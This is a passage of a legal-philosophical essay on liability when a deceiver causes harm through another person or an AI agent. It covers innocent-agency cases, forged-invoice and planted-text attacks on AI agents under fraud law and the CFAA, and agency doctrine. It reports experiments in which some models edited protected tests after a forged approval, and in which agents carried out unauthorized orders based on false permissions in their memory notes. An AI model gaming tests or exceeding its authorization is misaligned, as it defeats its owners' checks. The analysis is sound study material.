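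Southern pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. A court convicted Gallimore of the same offence and sentenced her to ten years, with five suspended. Justice Lacy upheld her conviction in 1993 and said that the doctrine of innocent agency did not apply, because Southern was himself guilty of the crime. The prosecution did not need the doctrine, because involuntary manslaughter requires criminal negligence and a death can have more than one legal cause. Gallimore should have foreseen that a husband who heard her story might get into a fight, and she had several chances to prevent it.

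The two decisions suggest that innocent agency matters most for crimes of intention, where the prosecution must tie the deceiver to a particular act. For crimes of recklessness or negligence, the prosecution often only has to prove that the lie was dangerous and led to the death.

### The Cat King

Germany's criminal code similarly punishes anyone who commits an offence "through another", normally someone who is not guilty because, for example, they were mistaken or threatened. German judges have also convicted a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator", who controls a person guilty of the same crime.

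The leading case is the Cat King case. Kretschmer (2020), in *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)*, remarks that students would shake their heads if a lecturer set it as an exam question. A woman and a man, known in the reports as H and P, persuaded the suggestible R that an ancient evil being called the Cat King was threatening the world. R was a police officer, according to lecture slides from the University of Zurich, *Täterschaft und Teilnahme (Alleintäter und mittelbare Täter)*. H and P used acting tricks, pretended powers of hypnosis and clairvoyance, and mystical rites, at first for their own amusement.

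In 1986 H learned that a former boyfriend had married, and out of jealousy she decided to have his wife killed. She told R that the Cat King demanded the woman as a sacrifice and would otherwise kill millions of people. R recognized that this would be murder and cited the commandment against killing. H and P told him that it did not apply to a divine mission. R went to the woman's flower shop, pretended to want roses, and stabbed her. Other people came to her aid and she survived.

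The trial court convicted all three of attempted murder. It sentenced H and P to life imprisonment and R to nine years, and ordered R placed in a psychiatric hospital. In 1988 the Federal Court of Justice considered R's mistake in two parts. He wrongly believed there was a danger, but even a real danger would not have justified the stabbing, since German law does not allow one innocent life to be weighed against others. His remaining mistake was therefore about what the law permits, and it did not clear him because he could have avoided it.

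The court then had to decide whether H and P could be perpetrators even though R was guilty himself. It refused to set a rigid rule and looked at the kind and extent of R's mistake and how strongly H and P had influenced him. It held that they were perpetrators because they had deliberately created R's delusion and used it to set off and steer the attack.

Critics favour a stricter principle of responsibility, under which a person who is fully answerable for a crime cannot also be someone else's instrument. On that view, H and P instigated R's crime but did not commit it. The German code punishes instigators in the same way as perpetrators, so calling H and P instigators affects their punishment less than it might seem.

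Kretschmer objects that if the Cat King had demanded the destruction of a painting, the court's reasoning would have favoured R, because the law allows people to damage property to save lives. Kretschmer thinks a secular legal system should give no weight to a superstitious mistake. But that would treat R much like someone who had slashed the painting out of malice, even though two people had spent a long time producing R's delusion.

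### The Wichita hoax call

In December 2017, two people playing *Call of Duty: WWII* online argued over a $1.50 bet. CBS News reported that an Ohio gamer recruited Tyler Barriss, a Californian, to "swat" a player in Wichita, Kansas, by making a false emergency call that would send armed police to the player's home. The address they used was out of date.

The Tenth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the region, recounts that Barriss's call led officers to believe a man had killed his father and was holding the rest of his family at gunpoint. They surrounded the home of Andrew Finch, who was 28 and had nothing to do with the quarrel. According to Colorado Lawyer's *Finch v. Rapp*, some officers thought Finch was reaching for a weapon, while others saw no threat. Officer Justin Rapp believed Finch was drawing a gun and fired one shot. Finch, who was unarmed, died within minutes.

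Barriss pleaded guilty to making a false report resulting in a death, and to cyberstalking, conspiracy and dozens of other hoaxes. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Kansas, *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*). The false-report offence consists of the lie and the resulting death, so prosecutors did not have to show that Rapp was anybody's innocent agent. Casey Viner, the Ohio gamer, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and obstructing justice. He was sentenced to 15 months and ordered to pay $2,500 in restitution (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Kansas, *Ohio Gamer Sentenced In Deadly Swatting Case*).

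The district attorney did not charge Rapp, and the police department later promoted him (Sunflower State Radio, *Appeals court allows lawsuit against Wichita police officer to proceed*, 2022). Finch's family sued Rapp and the city for excessive force. The trial judge ruled for the city but let the claim against Rapp continue, because a reasonable jury could find that Finch had been unarmed and unthreatening. The appeals court upheld both rulings (Justia, *Finch, et al. v. Rapp*, 2022). In 2023 the city agreed to pay $5 million to settle the case.

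Barriss's lie explains why armed officers were outside Finch's house and why they expected a killer. It does not fully explain why Rapp thought he saw a gun, since other officers responded to the same call and did not think Finch was a threat. A deceived person can blame the deceiver for the false beliefs the lie produced, but has to answer for his own further mistakes.

| Case | Deceiver | Person deceived |
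|---|---|---|
| Bailey | Guilty of involuntary manslaughter | Officers acted in self-defence |
| Gallimore | Guilty of involuntary manslaughter | Southern guilty of the same offence |
| Cat King | H and P guilty of attempted murder | R guilty of the same offence, with a shorter sentence |
| Wichita | Barriss guilty of making a false report resulting in a death | Rapp not charged; civil claim allowed to continue |

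Criminal courts judge each person's conduct and mental state separately, so one person's guilt does not reduce another's. Southern's guilty plea did not make Gallimore less guilty, and R would have been no less guilty if H and P had received longer sentences. Compensation is different because there is only one loss to make good, so whatever one defendant pays, the others do not have to pay.

### How people judge someone who was manipulated

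Outside court, people seem to blame a wrongdoer less when somebody else planned the wrong. The psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw tested this in *Manipulating Morality* (2015), which reports five studies. Participants read about a person who did something immoral in a difficult situation that a third party had brought about. The researchers varied whether the third party had intended the immoral act. Participants placed less blame on the person who committed the act when the third party had intended it.

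The effect appeared only if the act closely matched what the third party intended. Phillips and Shaw traced it to a judgement about causation, in which participants saw the third party as controlling the person who acted. They also tested two other explanations, neither of which accounted for the result. One was that participants had a limited amount of blame to hand out and gave most of it to the third party. The other was that the intended situation seemed harder to resist.

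Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo ran seven experiments on a similar question in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017). They too found that people hold someone less responsible when she has been manipulated. The reduction was greatest when the manipulator bypassed her mental states, so that what she thought or wanted made little difference to the outcome.

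If these findings carry over to deception, the shopping centre guard would get more sympathy than Rapp, because the hoax caller wanted her to attack the shopper and she did. Barriss wanted armed police at a door, but he may not have intended a death.

It is harder to say whether people *should* judge this way. Suppose the guard had received the same warning from an honest caller who had mistaken an umbrella for a rifle. She would have had the same information and the same chance to check it, so any carelessness would be the same in both cases, and the caller's intentions seem irrelevant to her fault.

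A competent liar designs the story to survive the checks that people normally make, as the hoax caller did when he arranged for an accomplice to answer the phone. Falling for a lie like that is weaker evidence of carelessness than falling for an accidental error that a moment's attention would have exposed. This is a reason to look closely at how good the deception was, but it doesn't excuse a guard who seizes a man who plainly doesn't match the description.

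The wrongdoers in both sets of experiments were human. People might have less sympathy for a company whose software an attacker has fooled, particularly if the company chose to let the software act without supervision.

### When the deceived party is an AI agent

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy applied innocent agency to machines in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), which proposed three models of liability. In the first, perpetration through another, the law treats the AI system like a child or a person without mental capacity and holds whoever used it responsible for the offence. Hallevy's examples are a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn down the factory at night and an owner who orders a household robot to attack someone. The second model covers programmers and users who did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it as a natural and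 probable consequence of their actions. In the third, the system itself is criminally liable.

The first model extends easily to an outsider who deceives someone else's agent. In variant C of the invoice case, nobody at the manufacturer reviewed the forged bank details. The attacker caused the agent to send him £40,000, and he had every mental state a prosecutor would need to prove.

A simpler view is that the software is a tool the attacker used. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, defends this view with an example from war. A cyber specialist secretly alters the data used to train an enemy's targeting system, so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's commanders unknowingly use the altered system, and it strikes civilians, as the specialist intended. Some scholars would say that he committed the crime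 through another. Coco objects that an AI system is not a person. In his view the specialist is a direct perpetrator, much as if he had pulled a trigger, if tampering with data can count as an "attack" under the law of war.

Coco adds that the choice makes little practical difference, because the human is a perpetrator on either view. The invoice case supports him. In variant A the innocent agent was an employee who approved the forged details, while in variant C there was only software. It would be odd if the thief were less guilty in variant C because the manufacturer had switched off a setting.

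The tool view fits the *Model Penal Code* better, since section 2.06(2)(a) refers to an innocent "person". It also avoids the difficulty in *Gallimore*. A tool cannot be guilty of manslaughter or theft, so guilt can never prevent a court from treating it as the attacker's instrument.

However, an AI agent, unlike a pistol, can make decisions. Mukherjee and Chang, writing mainly about civil liability, argue that modern AI is neither a closely controlled tool nor a person who can answer for itself. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material that the user never mentioned. The user's request is only weakly connected to the copying, so it is hard to say that the user did it.

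An attacker's lie is usually more closely connected to the harm. The forged notice gave one new account number, and the agent paid the money into that account. The comparison with a pistol weakens as the agent has more to decide. If an attacker merely told an agent that its owner was in danger, and the agent responded by emptying a stranger's bank account, the prosecution would have to prove much more about what the attacker expected.

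Prosecutors may need neither theory for ordinary fraud. Under section 2 of England's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. The offence is complete when the person makes the representation, even if nobody believes it. The Act also covers false statements submitted to a system or device designed to respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The thief is therefore guilty in all three variants, and would have been even if the agent had rejected the notice.

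On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 4 directs the US Attorney General to prioritize enforcement against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer, or who uses AI during such illegal access to further another crime. It names the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer access and wire fraud, and gives "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully as an example.

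The order sets priorities under existing statutes and does not change what counts as a crime. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, likewise concludes that section 4 creates no new structure of criminal liability. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

Its wording also fits some attackers better than others. An intruder who sends his own agent into a company's network is plainly covered. Someone who emails a lie to the company's agent may be "using" AI too, but section 4 applies only if there was illegal access or damage to a computer, and sending a false invoice to an address that accepts invoices may involve neither. He could still be charged with wire fraud, because the order doesn't change that statute.

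None of this clears the people around the agent. In variant B, the forged notice explains why the agent had the new account number, but not why it paid after recording that the name did not match. The agent's position resembles Rapp's, except that the agent cannot be a defendant, so any fault must lie with the people who built it or allowed it to pay. None of them knew about the thief, so they are not guilty of theft or fraud, but they may still deserve moral blame or owe compensation.

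### Harm the attacker did not foresee

The thief in the invoice case got exactly what he wanted, but a tricked agent sometimes does more than the attacker wanted. Suppose an AI agent controls the doors and cooling in a warehouse. An attacker who wants to steal phones sends it a forged fire service message announcing an evacuation drill. The agent unlocks the doors, as he hoped. It also follows the site's fire procedure and cuts the power to a cold store, spoiling £200,000 worth of vaccines.

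The attacker is guilty of stealing the phones. In English law, whether he is also guilty of criminal damage to the vaccines depends on what he foresaw. If he had read the fire procedure and knew the power was virtually certain to go off, a jury could find that he intended the damage, even though he had no interest in vaccines. If he realized something in the warehouse might spoil and went ahead anyway, he was reckless, which is enough to convict him. If the possibility never occurred to him, he is not guilty of criminal damage, however obvious it would have been to someone else.

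Hallevy's second model is harsher. An attacker who uses an AI system for one crime would also be liable for a further crime that was a natural and probable consequence of the first, as if he had committed it knowingly and willingly. An advantage of this model is that nobody could escape liability by failing to think about what the agent might do.

But the natural and probable consequences rule would convict people of crimes that require intention because they failed to foresee them. The *Model Penal Code* leaves the rule out of its provisions on accomplices. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that even actual foresight of an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of intention, not a substitute for it. It would be strange to require less proof because the accomplice was a machine.

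Prosecutors must prove even more under international criminal law. Coco notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. The cyber specialist in his example wanted the weapon to hit hospitals. A specialist who corrupted the same data only to make the weapon useless, and never imagined that it would select hospitals, would probably not be convicted of that crime in either court.

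Attackers could argue in their defence that they often cannot know what an AI agent will do in response to a lie. That argument is good against a charge that requires intention but much weaker against one that requires recklessness, because a person can consciously take a risk without knowing how the harm will come about. Bailey could not have predicted who would fire first, but he knew he was sending armed police to a drunk, angry and nearly blind man with a gun. Likewise, an attacker who knows that an agent controls a building's power, and lies to it about an emergency, may well be aware that he is putting property or people at risk.

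Civil law protects the phone thief less than criminal law does. In England, someone who deliberately deceives another person must compensate the victim for all the loss that results directly from the deceit, even loss the deceiver could not have foreseen. A court could acquit the thief of damaging the vaccines and still order him to pay for them.

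## Was the act authorized if the permission rested on a lie?

In every variant of the invoice case, the manufacturer allowed its AI agent to pay suppliers, and the agent paid a thief. The manufacturer's managing director and the software firm use "authorized" in different senses when they talk about that payment. The director can fairly say that nobody authorized it, and the firm can fairly answer that the manufacturer authorized it in advance by connecting the agent to its bank account and setting the limit at £50,000.

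### Three meanings of "authorized"

An engineer who calls a payment authorized often means that the agent presented a valid key and the bank's computer accepted it. A stolen key would have worked too, so this shows only that the agent was able to pay.

When the software firm says the payment was authorized, it means that the manufacturer had permitted that kind of act. The manufacturer allowed payments of up to £50,000 to suppliers, and this one was for £40,000. Such permission has to be general, because an owner who checked every invoice herself would gain little from having an agent.

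The managing director is thinking of permission given for this particular payment by someone who knew the facts. Nobody at the manufacturer would have agreed to send £40,000 to a thief. The employee in variant A approved the new account but thought it was the supplier's.

English theft law contains a version of the managing director's idea. Under section 2 of the Theft Act 1968, a person is not dishonest if she takes property believing that the owner would consent if he knew of the taking and its circumstances. A house-sitter who burns the last of the owner's firewood to keep the pipes from freezing can rely on this even though she never asked.

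An agent acting on a lie usually has working credentials and permission for that kind of act, but its permission doesn't cover this particular act given the true facts. Whether the act still counts as authorized depends on who is relying on the permission.

### Consent that does not protect the liar

In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Gomez* (1992), a shop assistant persuaded his manager to authorize a sale paid for with two stolen cheques by saying that they were "as good as cash", according to e-lawresources' *DPP v Gomez*. The bank refused to honour the cheques. At his trial for theft, the assistant argued that he could not have stolen goods that the manager had agreed to hand over.

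The House of Lords held, by four votes to one, that the manager's consent gave the assistant no defence. The majority followed the case of the taxi driver and the tourist's wallet, in which the owner's consent did not prevent an appropriation, the conduct element of theft. The manager's consent did pass ownership of the goods to the buyer, subject to the shop's right to cancel the sale.

The House of Lords went further in *Hinks* (2000). A woman had accepted daily payments from a man of limited intelligence over eight months and said they were gifts. The majority held that accepting even a valid gift can be an appropriation. A defendant's belief that the owner consented is still relevant to whether the defendant was dishonest. English judges have therefore defined the act without reference to permission and treated beliefs about permission as part of the mental state.

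Parsons, in *Dishonest appropriation after Gomez and Hinks*, argues that *Gomez* broke down the Theft Act's distinction between the simple thief and the deceitful rogue. He adds that after *Hinks*, the conduct element of theft no longer requires any violation of property rights, so liability depends almost entirely on dishonesty.

Other offences make lack of consent part of the conduct. In *Whittaker v Campbell*, in the early 1980s, two men hired a van using somebody else's driving licence. The court held that they had not taken it without the owner's consent, because he had agreed to the hire, even though they had deceived him into agreeing.

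The employee's approval in variant A does not protect the invoice thief from liability, though a prosecutor might not charge him with theft. In *R v Preddy* (1996), the House of Lords held that people who got electronic transfers through fraudulent mortgage applications had not obtained property by deception. According to a 2018 textbook update from Oxford University Press, whether tricking an account holder into making a payment is an appropriation depends on the circumstances. The Fraud Act avoids this problem by making the lie itself a crime.

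### The customer who insisted on paying

Lawyers have long distinguished a lie about the nature of an act from one about the reasons for doing it. In *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869), an elderly man with poor eyesight signed the back of a bill of exchange after being told it was a guarantee. The judges held that he would owe nothing on the bill if he had not been careless, because he never meant to sign that kind of document. If he had known it was a bill but signed because of a lie about the borrower's wealth, the lie would have concerned only his reasons for signing, and an innocent person who later acquired the bill could have enforced it against him.

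In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, the customer knew what she was signing. In 2018 a fraudster who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority told Fiona Philipp and her husband that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". She went to her branch twice and sent a total of £700,000 to two companies in the United Arab Emirates. The bank telephoned her each time, and she confirmed the payment. A police officer had already visited the couple to warn them, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police.

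Mrs Philipp sued the bank, arguing that it should have held back the payments because it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Her lawyers said that her instructions did not reflect her real intention, which was to keep her money safe. Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, rejected this argument. A person who acts on a false belief still intends to do what she does, even if somebody else's lie caused the belief. He quoted an earlier judge's phrase, "Fraud does not negative intention", in which "negative" means cancel.

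Her orders were therefore valid, and the bank had a strict duty to carry them out. The lie gave her a right to recover the money from the fraudster, but not to undo her instructions to the bank, which had not deceived her. The court let one part of her claim continue, that the bank should have tried sooner to recall the money after she reported the fraud. By the time of the ruling, Parliament had passed a law to make banks reimburse some victims.

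Permission obtained by a lie can thus fail to protect the liar but still protect an innocent person who relied on it. The manufacturer's bank, for example, would have a strong argument that it was entitled to pay if it received a clear payment order through the channel the manufacturer had set up.

Lord Leggatt also discussed a possible limit on the duty to obey, which matters more for variant B. An Australian judge had given the example of a carrier who is told to leave goods on a particular loading platform but finds the factory on fire when he arrives. Nobody would expect him to follow the order. The judge proposed that a bank should likewise not make a payment if a reasonable banker would know that the customer, knowing what the bank knew, would not want it made. The UK Supreme Court did not decide whether this was the right test. The test would not have helped Mrs Philipp before the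 police contacted the bank, because she already knew the amounts, the destination and the names of the companies.

In variant B, the agent did have information that its user lacked, the mismatch in its own log, so it resembles the carrier at the burning factory. A human bookkeeper who noticed the mismatch could hardly say that the general instruction to pay suppliers covered the case.

### Actual and apparent authority

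Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, and it has two main kinds of authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to apply agency law to companies that deploy AI agents, though the software itself is probably not an agent in the legal sense.

Actual authority comes from what the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, has communicated to the agent. It can be express, as when a user sets a spending limit, or implied, as when a user has watched the software reorder stationery for months without objecting. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led other people to believe. A steel merchant who has dealt with a firm's purchasing agent for years can usually enforce an order even if the firm had privately told the agent to stop buying steel.

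The limits of actual and apparent authority are clearest when an agent is dishonest. In the 1920s Sir Harold Reckitt went abroad and gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques on his account "without restriction". Terrington used one of these cheques to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held that he had no actual authority to do so, because no reasonable person gives an agent permission to steal from him. The car dealers could not rely on apparent authority either. They could see that Terrington was paying a private debt with another man's money, and someone who has reason to doubt an agent's authority must make reasonable inquiries.

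An AI agent that falls for a forgery is not stealing from its user, so the Rolls-Royce case does not remove its authority. Its authority depends on what the user had told it to do. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to do the act. English law is similar where instructions are unclear. An agent who acts on an honest and reasonable reading of them does not break her contract, though she may have to ask if the ambiguity is obvious and there is time.

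A principal can also authorize an act after the fact, which lawyers call ratification. If the principal learns of an unauthorized act and knowingly accepts the benefits, a court may treat the act as authorized from the start.

### Can authorization and belief be kept apart?

The *Restatement* test threatens the separation of act, authorization and belief, because it makes authorization depend on what the agent could reasonably believe. The earlier table has the same authorization entry for variants A and B because the agent's permissions that day were the same in both. But in B the agent had just recorded a mismatch, so it could not reasonably believe that the manufacturer wanted the money sent. Under the test, the payment was probably authorized in A and probably unauthorized in B, and the only difference is what the agent had reason to believe. Blaming the agent's makers once for the unreasonable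 belief and again for the unauthorized payment would therefore count the same fault twice.

The act is also hard to isolate from the agent's belief. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. Davidson held that these are several descriptions of one act. "Paying a supplier" and "paying a thief" likewise describe one transfer of £40,000. People permit an act under a particular description, and the manufacturer permitted paying a supplier but would have forbidden paying a thief. Whoever decides whether the transfer was authorized has to choose a description. If they choose the one the agent had in mind, its belief becomes part of the account of what it did. Choosing the true description makes nearly every act based on a lie unauthorized, however careful everybody was. A critic can conclude that the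 only real question is what the agent reasonably thought it was doing.

The same difficulty undermines the distinction between lies about an act's nature and lies about its reasons. The employee in variant A knew he was approving a change of bank details but was wrong about whose account it was. His mistake was about the act's nature if the act was "paying our supplier", but about the reasons for it if the act was "paying this account".

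The best reply first describes the act in terms that neither side disputes, such as that £40,000 moved from one numbered account to another at a certain time. The next step is to establish what the manufacturer had permitted, in the words it used, and then what the agent believed. These are separate questions, though their answers can depend on some of the same facts, just as a patient's temperature helps a doctor decide both whether he has an infection and whether he is fit to travel.

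An agent's belief that it has permission can be entirely reasonable even when its act is unauthorized. Suppose the attacker had impersonated the managing director and told the agent to pay £40,000 to a new consultant. However convincing the message, the agent would have had no actual authority, because the manufacturer hadn't given that instruction. In variant C, by contrast, the agent has a good claim to actual authority, because the manufacturer really had told it to pay suppliers without checking new details with an employee, and the attacker lied about which account was the supplier's. Authority can also change after the act, since a principal can ratify it a week later without changing what the agent believed when it acted.

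The reply does not make authorization wholly independent of belief. In variant B the mismatch is relevant to both, and a fair assessment should count it only once. An entry in the authorization column also has to say more than "yes": it has to state who gave the permission, in what terms, and who is now relying on it. Lord Leggatt had to consider who was relying on the instruction in *Philipp*, because the bank could rely on it but the fraudster could not.

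### Closed gates and planted text

American computer crime law treats authorization differently. Several offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking, require a person to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed their authorized access.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had a valid login for a law enforcement database and permission to search it for police purposes. He ran a licence-plate search in return for money, which his department's policy forbade. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered whether he had also broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

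The justices decided by six to three that Van Buren had not exceeded his authorized access. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the ruling means that people do that only when they obtain information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Justice Barrett described this as a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. The database was open to Van Buren, so his reasons for entering it didn't matter. The Court did not decide what counts as a gate, though the legal scholar Orin Kerr had urged it to require a technological barrier, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

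Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that this leaves a gap when someone deceives an AI agent with planted text. The attacker puts the text on his own page or in his own document. The agent, which is allowed to read it, then uses its own valid credentials to do something its user never wanted. Neither of them has bypassed an access restriction, so on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has exceeded authorized access.

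One answer is that the CFAA does not always require access. According to Berris (2020), a report for Congress, it also prohibits knowingly causing damage by transmitting a program, information, code or command, which an attacker can do without accessing a computer. Khanna doubts whether ordinary prose counts, but this objection seems weak because a sentence in plain English is information. Khanna also doubts whether an attacker who posts text on a web page has "caused" a transmission when the agent chose to fetch it. That objection is stronger when the text is on a public page than when the attacker emails it to the firm he wants to harm.

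The word "damage" is a more serious limit. The statute defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An attacker who gets an agent to delete a company's backups has caused damage, but getting it to pay a false invoice probably doesn't count, because the computers have accurately recorded a real payment. Copying private messages probably doesn't count either, because the originals remain intact.

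Khanna compares planted text with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. The form is open to the public, so in one sense that attacker passes no closed gate either. Kerr still considers SQL injection unauthorized, because it is contrary to the form's intended function and violates shared norms about how to properly get information from a server. If judges accept that reasoning, something other than a password prompt can count as a gate.

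The comparison with SQL injection works well for planted commands, since both attacks exploit software that fails to separate commands from the data it processes. It works less well for access, because the SQL attacker sends text to the victim's server and gets data back, while someone who plants text on his own page may never connect to the victim's computer. It hardly fits the forged notice in the invoice case, which contains a falsehood but no command. Fraud is a more natural charge there than trespass.

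Prosecutors could also use section 2(b) of title 18, a federal statute on accomplices that punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be an offence if he had performed it himself. An attacker who opened the user's mailbox himself would be entering without permission. A prosecutor could argue, as under the doctrine of innocent agency, that getting the user's own agent to open it makes no difference. The gap is therefore smaller than Khanna suggests, though courts would have to accept that section 2(b) covers causing software to act.

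Khanna would close this gap by extending "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's objectives. That would need careful drafting, because Van Buren also acted outside the objectives for which he had access, and the Court declined to make a person's purpose the test.

Permission also has to come from someone entitled to give it. Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against this, finding that Amazon was likely to succeed under the CFAA because Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Nobody had lied to Comet, and on the judge's reasoning even fully informed customers could not give permission on Amazon's behalf. The judge relied on a 2016 ruling that a platform can withdraw a third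 party's access even if users have shared their passwords. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observes that this could let platforms veto the tools people use with their own accounts. The case has since gone to the Ninth Circuit.

### Agents that accept a false permission

Planted text does harm only if the agent acts on it. Two sets of experiments in 2026 tested how agents respond to false claims that they have permission.

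In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models software to repair. Each task contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass. The standing instructions prohibited the model from editing the tests. In some runs, the model also received a message falsely claiming that someone in authority had approved the edit.

Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the protected tests in 20 runs with the forged approval. GPT-5.6 Sol edited them in 2 of 18 runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited them in 1 of 14 and reversed the edit on its next turn. Both of Sol's edits came in the seven runs with strict instructions and a full set of editing tools, and it seriously considered the edit in five of those runs. In seven runs with the same instructions but more cumbersome tools, it considered the edit once and never made it.

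In other runs, the models read that another agent had edited the tests without consequences, and none of them did the same. So a claim of permission had an effect that a bad example did not, but three edits are too few to rank the models. The easier tools also made Sol more capable in general, so convenience may not be the whole explanation.

Legally, the forged approval gave Sol no actual authority, because it did not come from anyone entitled to lift the restriction. Whether accepting it was a reasonable mistake is a separate question. A careful employee with clear orders to leave a file alone would probably verify a message that reversed them. In one run, Sol did check the project's history for outside evidence.

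An agent can also invent a permission without anyone lying to it. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied agents that keep notes on what they may do. In one fictional case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from the caterer TableWorks for up to $6,000, and later restricts this to lunches. An accounting record then happens to list the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". That label ends up in the agent's notes, and the agent later places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

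The researchers split the work between two models. The writer read a company's messages and kept notes. The executor received a request and had only those notes to go by. A ledger hidden from both models recorded what was actually permitted. The researchers tested seven writers and two executors on tasks in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance.

When writers kept structured records and updated them message by message, as a long-running agent might, executors carried out an average of 27.7 per cent of the unauthorized requests, compared with 0.8 per cent when writers saw the whole history at once. In the worst domain, the records wrongly showed permission for 45.4 per cent of unauthorized requests.

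The team then took notes that contained a false permission and ran the same request with those notes and with corrected ones. Executors performed the unauthorized action in 99.0 per cent of trials with the false notes and in 1 of 390 trials with the corrected notes. Since nothing else had changed, the false notes caused the unauthorized actions.

The 99.0 per cent figure measures how faithfully a reliable agent follows its own records. It does not show that the executors were reckless, because Cerruti and colleagues had chosen two that made no errors when their notes were correct. The cases were also synthetic, and real companies may keep better or worse histories. But the two executors gave almost the same results when they worked from the same notes, which suggests that replacing the model that acts is of little use if the notes are wrong.

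Some of the false permissions came from the agent's own activity. When the researchers fed a log of the executor's decisions back into the history, writers created 171 permission records that cited only those log entries. A comparison group given neutral messages produced 4. A clerk would make the same mistake if he found a note that he had once ordered coffee and concluded that someone must have allowed it.

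Stricter record-keeping had mixed results. Deleting every record that cited anyone without power to grant permission reduced unauthorized actions from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests that the agents carried out from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, because many genuine permissions also cited a colleague without that power. Telling writers to record only what an authorized approver had granted worked well in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it nearly doubled unauthorized actions, from 10.5 to 20.4 per cent. Writers there more often produced malformed updates, which the system rejected, so old permissions stayed in force.

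The refreshments order shows why these notes cannot stand in for authorization. The executor had good reason to trust its records, but the manager had said lunches only, and the mistake in the agent's own files did not come from the manager. The order was therefore outside the agent's actual authority. TableWorks might still be entitled to payment if the company had put the agent in charge of its catering and nothing about the order looked odd.

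## Can an AI agent hold a belief at all?

The agent that ordered $6,000 of refreshments had notes that wrongly listed refreshments as permitted, so it is natural to say it believed the order was allowed. But a wrong account number in a spreadsheet can also cause money to go to the wrong place, and nobody would say the spreadsheet believed anything.

If an AI agent is like the spreadsheet, "the attacker deceived the agent" only means that he fed it false data. A court would be dealing with a product that failed on bad input, and it couldn't sensibly ask whether the agent's mistake was reasonable. If agents can hold beliefs, the court could ask that, and the answer could help show whether the people behind the agent were at fault.

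Philosophers have not settled whether an AI agent can hold a belief. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call it controversial whether today's systems have beliefs, but see good arguments that they may. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a system has beliefs if it has the right, sufficiently complex capabilities, whatever it is made of. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) similarly suggests that believing something involves being disposed to reason and act as if it is true. A critic can reply that a machine might do all this without understanding anything. Courts may not need to decide who is right if they can find out what the agent treated as true.

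### A test based on behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues proposed a way to find out in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They replaced belief as a state of mind with acceptance, which depends only on behaviour, as Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule explain in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). An agent believes a proposition, in this sense, if it meets two conditions:

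1. It acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true.
2. It would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a simple game. The first player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise. The second player cannot see which, and wants to attack only if the first is weak. The first player always defends, so the second never attacks. When the first player is weak, the second falsely believes that the first is strong, because the second holds back as it would against a strong opponent and would have attacked if it had seen the weakness.

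The game also shows that the definition counts a player as believing something whether the player is certain of it or only thinks it probable. The second player is acting on a probability, and a person in its place might say, "He's probably strong, so I'll leave him alone." Criminal law needs to distinguish these cases, because only someone who knows they might be wrong can be reckless.

For the invoice agent, the proposition is that the new account belongs to the supplier. The agent paid, so it meets the first condition in all three variants. The second condition concerns what it would have done if it had observed that the account was somebody else's, which the payment alone doesn't show. An engineer could run the agent again with the same invoice and forged notice, and add a bank record that names the true account holder. If the agent now refuses to pay, it had accepted that the account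 was the supplier's, and the forgery deceived it in a meaningful sense. If it pays anyway, the owner's identity made no difference to what it did, and its belief is what Starace and colleagues call unidentifiable. The test would then show only that the forgery gave the agent an account number.

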